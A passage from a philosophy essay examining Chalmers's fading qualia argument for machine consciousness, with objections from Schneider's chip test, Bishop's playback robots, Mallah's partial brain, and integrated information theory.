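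The small size of each step is a reason to doubt a sudden loss, but it doesn't make Joe's judgements any more reliable. If replacing one neuron never makes a trustworthy witness untrustworthy, then Robot is trustworthy if Chalmers is, but anyone who doubts Robot can use the same rule to doubt Chalmers. Gradual changes are also easier to miss than abrupt ones. Some people, for example, learn that their hearing has declined only when they have it tested.

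A commenter on the 2022 post offered a case closer to Joe's. Someone repeatedly asks a man whether he is attending to the colour red and consciously experiencing it. His attention drifts, but he keeps answering "yes and yes" mechanically until the answers mean nothing. The commenter suggested that Joe's chips would also keep signalling to the rest of his brain that he was paying attention, so he would never realize he had drifted. Schwitzgebel agreed that this is basically the worry Chalmers doesn't address.

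**Joe is conscious.** This difference holds by hypothesis, and it is the one that Chalmers can best defend.

### What Joe's consciousness adds

Chalmers excuses Robot's mistake because, in a sense, "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe is conscious, and the coherence premise covers only conscious subjects. Chalmers can therefore argue that a reader's distrust of Robot should not extend to subjects like Joe. He can also set aside stage 99, which may have no experience, and ask only about a subject in the middle of the series who plainly has some.

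This answers the charge that the combination is unstable. It is consistent to trust conscious subjects and distrust unconscious ones, because consciousness is a relevant difference between them. The reader can't object that Joe may not be conscious either, because if nobody in the middle of the row has reduced experience, then either experience disappears suddenly or Mogensen is right that there is no fact of the matter.

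It is much less clear that the reply gives her a reason to adopt the policy. Suppose a museum guide has memorized a description of a painting's brilliant reds and recites it whatever is on the wall. If visitors wouldn't rely on him in front of a bare wall, learning that a badly faded canvas hangs there gives them no reason to start, because he would say the same thing either way. Joe's faint pink seems to do as little to support his judgement that he sees bright red, since the same processing would have produced that judgement without the pink.

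Chalmers could answer that the original subject is like the guide too. The firing of his neurons is enough to explain what he says about the uniforms, and yet he is right about his experience. On Chalmers's view, some law must keep his experience in step with his judgements, and it would be odd if that law stopped holding when the material changed. This is a fair answer to the analogy, but it repeats the coherence premise and so assumes that the law covers half-silicon brains, which is the point in question.

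Alex Popescu, commenting on Schwitzgebel's 2022 post, defended Chalmers by taking the argument's target to be someone like Searle, who believes that our most direct beliefs about experience are partly made of experience. Such a reader will grant that Joe really introspects as soon as she grants that he is conscious. But she will also think that Joe's belief changes as his experience fades, so she will reject the premise that his judgements stay the same. Popescu thought that any dualist about experience ought to agree with her. Schwitzgebel replied that he had long thought Chalmers's whole position fails at its account of judgements about experience.

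The argument may still have some force for an undecided reader. Suppose she thinks it 50 per cent likely that Robot would have no experience, but gives only 5 per cent to a sudden loss of experience somewhere in the row of intermediate cases and 5 per cent to a rational, conscious Joe who is badly wrong about his own experience. If she sees no other way for experience to disappear, Robot can be unconscious only if one of these two things is true, so she should think that at most 10 per cent likely. She has to change at least one of her estimates, and she might not have noticed the conflict without thinking about Joe.

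Chalmers wants an undecided reader to lower her 50 per cent credence that silicon doesn't support experience. She could instead raise her credence that Joe is mistaken from 5 to 45 per cent, and Schwitzgebel gives her a reason to do so. When he discusses the dancing qualia experiment, he imagines someone with excellent eyesight looking at a red tree fifty feet away through a device that turns red light into green. The viewer will certainly take the tree to be green. Joe's case is similar. If silicon doesn't support experience, his chips still send the signals that normally go with bright red, so his mistake is no more mysterious than the viewer's. This removes much of the reason for the 5 per cent figure. Schwitzgebel allows that a world in which Joe is right is simpler, so the reader should probably move a little toward Chalmers. But he points out that she was worried from the start that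 nature might be untidy in this respect.

Schwitzgebel doesn't reject the conclusion that a silicon isomorph would be conscious, but he prefers to support a similar conclusion with an argument about aliens that doesn't depend on anyone's introspection. The universe probably contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways and have bodies radically unlike ours, and humans would be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material for experience.

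### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) proposes using the patient's own report as evidence. In a reply on Schwitzgebel's blog, she imagines a clinic in 2045 that offers to replace parts of an ageing brain with microchips. The patient stays awake while surgeons replace a region responsible for some aspect of her consciousness, and she checks whether she has lost anything, such as part of her visual field. If she has, she "will probably notice". If engineers tried for years and never made a chip that avoided the loss, we should perhaps conclude that the material can't support experience. If the chips work, the material can support experience, although a particular machine built from it might still have the wrong organization.

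Schneider's set-up differs from Chalmers's because she thinks it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will be functional isomorphs. They may process information faster than the tissue they replace, or only roughly copy what it does. The patient's answer is therefore not settled in advance, so it can be evidence.

A patient's report of no loss is stronger evidence the more likely a patient who had lost experience would be to say so. The table is for someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the material supports experience and then hears the patient report no loss. It assumes that a patient with intact experience always reports no loss.

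| Chance that a patient who had lost experience would report it | Probability, after "no loss", that the material supports experience |
| --- | --- |
| 0% (the chip is a perfect isomorph) | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

Schneider's "probably" puts her in the lower half of the table. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, give reasons for thinking that a well-made chip belongs near the top. Schneider worries about chips that reproduce a brain's abilities well enough to convince the patient's family that nothing has happened. Suppose such a chip replaces a region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst. When the part of the brain responsible for introspection checks that region, the chip sends back nearly the same signal as the living tissue would have sent. The patient concludes, after careful reflection, that she is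 still thirsty. She could notice that the feeling had gone only if its absence changed some signal that reached her judgement.

Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the *audience problem*, and Schwitzgebel later turned it against Chalmers. Replacing the brain bit by bit and replacing it all at once end in the same silicon brain. Schneider doesn't trust that brain's claim to be conscious, but she does trust a patient's reports after a single small replacement, because it is plausible that neither intelligence nor consciousness would suddenly vanish with one small part. She expects any losses to appear a little at a time, so that the patient can catch them. Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that trusting the patient may be reasonable at the beginning. But the test needs the patient's introspection to be trustworthy at whatever stage the loss happens, and they find no argument that it would be.

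Schneider considered chips that deceive the patient, which she called "sham qualia chips." She argued that making one would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so we would know that it was a sham. Schwitzgebel wasn't sure that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody has to intend the deception. An engineer who honestly tries to copy what a brain region does for its neighbours will produce a chip that sends them the same signals the region would have sent. That seems right, and it is the main reason to doubt that the chip test can show whether a material supports experience.

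A report of loss doesn't settle much either. The chip may have a faulty connection, which is why Schneider requires a long record of failures before blaming the material. Even a long record would be hard to interpret, because a chip that did the region's job badly could also be expected to cause a patch of missing vision. A reader of Schneider's reply raised a stranger possibility. If surgeons replaced part of a man's brain with tissue from a friend's, and he lost some experience, nobody would infer that the friend's tissue couldn't support experience, since it might be supporting experience that wasn't the patient's.

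Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for gradual replacement. A silicon brain installed all at once might behave just like the original but work quite differently inside, for instance by passing signals forward through many stages where a living brain sends them back and forth in loops. Outsiders might never find out. Replacing one region at a time could expose the difference, because each chip would have to work with living neighbours. Supporters of integrated information theory, who think such differences in organization matter to consciousness, would have reason to be interested in the result.

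## Which organization has to be preserved

Joe is a problem for Chalmers's opponents only because he has the same functional organization as the original subject, neuron by neuron. If a brain kept the same activity but lost most of its organization, reasoning like Chalmers's would seem to prove too much, because it would imply that experience survives that loss. Defenders of integrated information theory have the opposite worry, that a copy could share the organization Chalmers cares about and still lack the causal structure they think experience requires.

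### A brain that plays back a recording

Suppose an electronic brain is conscious, and engineers record every state of each unit during ten minutes at the basketball game. They reset the brain and run it again with the same inputs, which presumably produces the same experience. During this second run, they replace the units one at a time with playback units that take no input from their neighbours and step through the recorded states. By the end, every unit is going through the same states as in the first run, but no unit is responding to any other.

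If the finished playback feels nothing, experience disappears somewhere along the series, and a half-converted system in the middle praises the bright uniforms just as Joe does. If Joe is too strange to believe in, this system seems to be too. In that case the playback must be conscious, which is hard to believe.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, used an argument of this kind against the view that running the right program is enough for experience. He started from a result of Hilary Putnam's, which can be illustrated with a wheel that Alan Turing described. The wheel clicks through three positions, one a second, unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, it passes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 in six seconds. A car's mileage counter might show six different readings in the same time. If we label the first and fourth readings "1", the second and fifth "2", and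 the third and sixth "3", the counter has gone through the wheel's states in the same order. The same labeling works with a rock, or with anything else whose physical state keeps changing.

Chalmers replied to Putnam that the mileage counter matches only one run of the wheel. If someone had applied the brake, the wheel would have stopped and the counter would have carried on, so the counter doesn't run the wheel's program. Philosophers call facts about what would have happened with other inputs *counterfactuals*.

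Bishop replied by describing a series of robots. The first has the fine-grained organization of a conscious being and keeps reporting the colour of a red square that never changes. Each later robot lacks one more branch of the program, always one that this input never triggers, until the last can go through only one fixed sequence of states. Neighbouring robots differ only in code that neither runs, and Bishop finds it implausible that deleting it could affect how the square looks. So if the first robot sees red, the last one does too. But a rock also goes through a matching sequence of states, so it would see red as well. Bishop concludes that, if functionalism were true, far too many things would have minds.

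The step from the last robot to the rock is the weakest. Each unit of the original brain corresponds to a separate physical part of a playback brain, which we could pick out without looking at the log, whereas we make up the correspondence for a rock afterwards. Someone could therefore accept that playbacks are conscious and deny that rocks are. But Chalmers could not comfortably do this, since he relies on counterfactuals to tell computers from rocks.

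### Is the playback a fair parallel?

The playback is not a functional isomorph of the original brain. In the bell-ringing counter with components A and B, for example, B switches to 1 at the second press and back to 0 at the fourth. Suppose a playback unit makes those changes at the same moments, whatever A does. The counter works as before if the user presses on schedule, but if he misses the second press, A is still at 1 when B switches to 1, so the bell rings at his second press instead of his fourth.

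Chalmers granted, for the sake of argument, that engineers could convert a system step by step in Bishop's way, but he replied on his website that the conversion would plausibly destroy the system's beliefs a little at a time, so the fading qualia argument doesn't apply. This fits the functional account of belief, on which part of believing that the uniforms are red is being ready to change your mind if someone shows you that the lights are tinted. A system that can only go through one series of states doesn't have that readiness. The same-judgement premise therefore fails for the half-converted system, and so does the rationality premise, since the system no longer responds to reasons.

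Bishop had anticipated part of this. He argued that if a fault froze a robot's image memory on a picture of a red square, the robot would stop responding to whatever was in front of its camera. But its program would read the same numbers as before, so its experience shouldn't change. Chalmers answered that such a robot is like a blind person, whose *thinking* is still sensitive to what happens in it. He compared an ordinary person, a blind person, and a humanoid programmed to go through one fixed series of brain states, and found it most plausible that only the first two are conscious.

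That is a good answer when engineers convert the whole brain evenly. But Mallah points out in *The partial brain thought experiment* that they could convert only part of it and leave alone the areas that form beliefs about experience. If only the visual areas play back a log, the subject can still reason and change his mind, and he still believes that he sees bright red. If playback units support no experience, he is wrong, much as Joe is.

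Chalmers has two replies. He can say that the subject's vision is impaired because it would no longer respond to anything new, so the coherence premise doesn't apply to him. Or he can say that the subject still has colour experience, because information about the colours still reaches the areas that control speech and action. The first reply is awkward because every signal in the subject's brain is correct for the whole ten minutes, and his vision counts as impaired only because of how it would have responded to something new. If that excuses a massive error about his own experience, an opponent can ask why having a half-silicon brain doesn't excuse Joe's.

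Mallah adds that a dualist could copy Chalmers's reply to Bishop and say that chips gradually destroy Joe's beliefs while preserving his behaviour. But the dualist's claim has less support. We use beliefs to predict what a person would do in other circumstances, which gives us an independent reason to think that beliefs depend on what the person would do, and we have no similar reason to think that they depend on neurons.

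### Experience that depends on what doesn't happen

Chalmers's view implies that experience can fade without any change in what each part of the brain does. In the playback, one could still point to a causal difference, since the units no longer change one another. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, constructed a case without even that difference.

Researchers simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light switched on both nodes, and all five neurons fired. Red light switched on one node, and only one neuron fired. The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then attached a simulated amplifier to each neuron. Each amplifier compared its neuron's voltage with the recording at each moment and injected current if the two differed. Under red light, the amplifiers supplied the missing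 input, so all five neurons fired as they had under green. Under green light, the neurons drove one another in the usual way and the amplifiers injected nothing.

In that last run, the amplifiers did nothing, yet the network could no longer have responded to red. Suppose the network were large enough to be conscious. If experience depends on computation, and computation depends on how a system would respond to other inputs, then switching on the idle amplifiers would change or remove the experience. Gidon and colleagues take this to show a gap between what brains do and how computational theories describe them.

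A functionalist could avoid this problem by defining a brain's organization by what its neurons would do with any outside devices switched off. Similarly, a learner in a dual-control car is steering it herself as long as the instructor never touches his wheel, even if he would have corrected every mistake. On this definition, the idle amplifiers make no difference, while playback units still lack the right organization because they don't respond to their neighbours. Chalmers would have to amend his definition slightly, since a neuron attached to an amplifier can't respond to new inputs. The amendment seems reasonable, but it requires a principled way to distinguish a brain from the devices attached to it.

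It also doesn't help with deletions inside the system. Suppose a surgeon removes neurons that would have stayed silent for the whole ten minutes anyway. If their silence made no difference to the others, the rest of the brain carries on exactly as before, but its organization is different. With enough removals, Chalmers has to allow that the experience fades. He was prepared to accept this because, he wrote, it is hard to see how *any* physical property could affect consciousness, so it isn't much harder to accept that some of the relevant properties concern what a system is disposed to do. That is consistent, but it makes his opponent's position look less strange, since someone who thinks that experience requires living tissue can at least point to something that is actually different about Joe.

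One could also deny that causes matter at all. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) conjectures that the dynamics of neural activity may matter for experience but that what causes them does not. On this view, replaying recorded activity into living neurons would bring the experience back, even if the neurons no longer affected one another, because nobody could tell from the inside how her neurons came to be in their states. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that causes are irrelevant, for the same reason that a patient's report of no change doesn't show that his chips support experience.

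### Removing parts instead of replacing them

Mallah, a functionalist, thinks that Bishop's dummy components distract from a simpler case. In this case, surgeons remove parts of a brain without replacing them, but supply the remaining tissue with exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent. The remainder then works just as it would have in the whole brain. As surgeons remove more tissue, the experience can't stay the same, because eventually no brain is left. Mallah also finds it implausible that experience would vanish suddenly. He concludes that it becomes *partial*, meaning that some of it goes missing while the rest stays much as it was.

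Mallah's example is mental arithmetic. A person adds 23 and 45, gets 68, and notes that there was nothing to carry. Surgeons then remove the parts that handle the units column and supply their signals from outside. The rest of the brain still adds 2 and 4 in the tens column, gets 6, and notes that there was nothing to carry. It believes it has added two-digit numbers, but it knows nothing about 3 plus 5 being 8. He allows that the remaining experience might also become fuzzier, but his argument doesn't need that.

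This gives computational theorists an answer to Bishop. A playback unit ignores its neighbours and sends out a fixed sequence of signals, so using one is equivalent to removing a part and supplying its signals from outside. Bishop's row of robots is then equivalent to a row of brains with more and more parts removed, and the last robot has no more experience than a brain with no parts left.

The arithmetic case involves only a mild mistake, since the remaining brain is right about the part of the sum it did. Mallah's other case is closer to Joe. If the surgeons remove the visual system but leave the areas that form beliefs about experience, the patient will believe he is seeing when he isn't. Mallah infers that it is not always implausible for a conscious system to be mistaken about its own experience. Chalmers can again reply that the patient is impaired, or that he still sees because the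 supplied signals work like a visual prosthesis. But the second reply commits him to the view that colour experience doesn't require the areas that process colour, as long as other areas receive the results.

Mallah notes that a determined dualist can use the partial brain against Chalmers. She can say that only the living part of Joe's brain produces experience, and that replacing the rest with chips is in effect removing it and supplying its signals from outside. On this view, Joe's colours never turn pale. He has some of the original experiences in full and lacks the rest.

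Chalmers could answer that the source of the supplied signals matters. A device that works them out by responding to the living tissue from moment to moment does the missing part's job, so the whole system keeps its organization. If the signals come from a log or a lucky coincidence, the organization is lost. Joe's chips are devices of the first kind. The dualist will say that the source makes no difference to experience, and Mallah's case doesn't refute her. But the case doesn't help her with the problem of Joe, who still describes bright uniforms he doesn't see when his visual areas are silicon.

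### Why integrated information theory predicts fading

According to integrated information theory, as on Chalmers's view, a system's causal powers matter to consciousness even when they are not being used. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch say in *Consciousness* (2015) that a cortical neuron that happens to be silent still contributes to experience, because its silence makes some past and future states of the brain more likely than others. If a drug prevented the same neuron from firing, it would contribute nothing, although its state would be the same.

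Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from features that they think every experience has, such as existing for its subject, being specific, and being a unified whole. They then require the physical basis of experience to have matching features. Its parts must affect one another as a whole that cannot be divided without losing something. The theory identifies an experience with the full structure of these causal powers. Φ ("phi") measures the amount of structure, and so the amount of experience.

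Two pairs of on-off units show roughly what integration means. In the first pair, each unit copies the other's last state. Anyone who knows the state of the pair can predict its next state exactly, which picks out one possibility in four, or 2 bits of information. If we cut the connections and feed each unit random signals instead, its own state no longer predicts anything about its next one, so all 2 bits belonged to the pair as a whole. In the second pair, each unit simply keeps its own state. The pair again yields 2 bits, but each unit yields 1 bit alone, and cutting the pair in two loses nothing. (The theory's actual measure is a good deal more complicated.)

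The theory doesn't require neurons. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that it presupposes no biological basis for consciousness. But the theory requires physical parts that affect one another in the right way, and a conventional computer apparently lacks them. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, consider a computer that simulates every neuron and synapse of a human brain. They argue that the simulated brain would lack a brain's causal powers, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space-time around the computer running it. The computer's physical parts, such as transistors, each connect to only a few others. Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little integrated information (Φ). This is a conjecture, because nobody can calculate Φ exactly for anything as large as a computer or a brain.

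The theory and Chalmers's principle therefore disagree about fewer systems than one might expect.

| Replacement for the brain | Is it an isomorph of the brain, neuron by neuron? | Experience according to integrated information theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A network without feedback that gives the same outputs | no | none |
| Units that play back a log | no | none |
| One chip per neuron, connected as the neurons were | yes | possibly as much as the brain's |
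| A conventional computer simulating every neuron | yes, if simulated neurons count as components | next to none |

The first row is Tononi and Koch's example of a "perfect" zombie. It isn't a counterexample to organizational invariance, because the network has different parts, connected differently. The disagreement is about the last row. Chalmers already accepts that one clerk keeping records on paper could have the organization of a brain, so he has little reason to exclude a computer. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he has asked for an explanation of why, on the theory, conventional computers couldn't be conscious.

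### Shanahan's version of the replacement story

Chalmers's series puts a chip where each neuron was, so it belongs in the third row and need not involve any fading. For this reason, Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* changes the scenario. Tiny robots at each neuron send its input signals to an outside computer, which works out the response and sends it back. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them has moved there too. The physical feedback loops gradually disappear, Φ falls, and the theory implies that the person's experience fades while his behavior stays the same.

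Shanahan's patient is Tononi himself, the theory's advocate, who doesn't know about the procedure. Shanahan thinks that the resulting Twin Tononi, on seeing a scan of his own head, would give up his objection to functionalism rather than his claim to be conscious. The real Tononi would then have to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious. This is awkward for him, but the twin's protests are no better evidence against the theory than any other patient's report.

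Shanahan's next case is meant to get past that impasse. Suppose the surgeons can switch the patient back to his living neurons. They torture him while he is running on the computer, switch him back, and tell him that he felt nothing. He can consistently reply that his memories are false but horrible to have. So the surgeons offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memories before they switch him back. If the theory is true, he would earn the money without suffering, yet Shanahan thinks nobody would accept.

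He is probably right about that, but the refusal shows only that people are not certain of their theories of consciousness. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of the theory still faces a one per cent chance of being tortured, and $10,000 is too little to justify that risk. A functionalist might turn down a similar bet on her own theory.

Shanahan's objection about self-knowledge is more serious. If Tononi knows that he is conscious, his consciousness should presumably play some part in his saying so. According to the theory, he is conscious because his brain has high Φ. But people don't measure their Φ before saying they are conscious, and the same chain of causes leads the twin, whose Φ is low, to say it too. It is hard to see why Tononi's claim is better founded than the twin's. Shanahan concedes that functionalists have the same difficulty, since people have no inner access to their brain's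 functional organization either.

Defenders of the theory can answer that people don't infer their own consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues treat the existence of one's own experience as immediate and impossible to doubt, because doubting is itself an experience. Only a conscious being has that kind of knowledge, so the twin lacks it. This answer covers the twin but not a patient halfway through the procedure, who has some experience but claims to have much more. On the theory, a lower Φ can mean fewer distinctions within an experience, so he is in Joe's position, insisting on shades that he doesn't experience. A defender of the theory has to reject the coherence premise or hold that the procedure has impaired him.

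### Which grain?

The defender can say that it *has* impaired him, in the respect that matters. Chalmers requires a description of a system to be fine enough to fix its behavioural dispositions. But the theory is about what a system is for itself, and its behaviour towards the rest of the world is a poor guide to that. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes an example from the theory's literature in which three systems, each with three units, have the same overall dynamics but different connections, and therefore different causal structures.

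The theory also has its own rule for choosing the level of description. Of the overlapping ways of dividing a system into parts and moments, only the one with the most integrated information counts. In a brain, Tononi and Koch expect this to be something like individual neurons or small groups of them, over perhaps a tenth of a second. In a computer, they expect it to be transistors, over the very short intervals of the machine's clock. The half-uploaded patient shares the original's organization at the level of neurons, but if Tononi and Koch are right, that level no longer counts for the part of him on the computer.

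A defender can therefore accept that the material makes no difference in itself and that systems with the same causal structure have the same experience. This is also a principle of organizational invariance, but for a different kind of organization. Chalmers's argument could support it too, if the replacements for the neurons preserved that causal structure.

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* points out that, under this rule, two levels might have exactly the same highest value, for example a large part of the cortex and a few neurons in the visual area. The theory would then need a further principle to determine which of them has the experience. Exact ties would presumably be rare, but near-ties are also a problem, because a tiny change can alter which set of parts has the highest value.

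Tononi and Koch accept a case of this kind. They say that if surgeons gradually weakened the 200 million fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, at some point a minimal change would split one mind into two. Suppose, with invented figures, that each half has a value of 6 on its own, and the whole brain's value falls from 6.01 to 5.99. The highest value hardly changes, but two subjects replace one, and each has only part of the earlier experience.

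Chalmers rejected sudden losses because they would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. Here every quantity changes smoothly, and the jump comes from the rule that only the maximum counts. Something similar could happen to a half-uploaded patient if the simulated part of his visual system dropped out of the main system at a single step. He would lose that part of his sight all at once but go on describing the uniforms.
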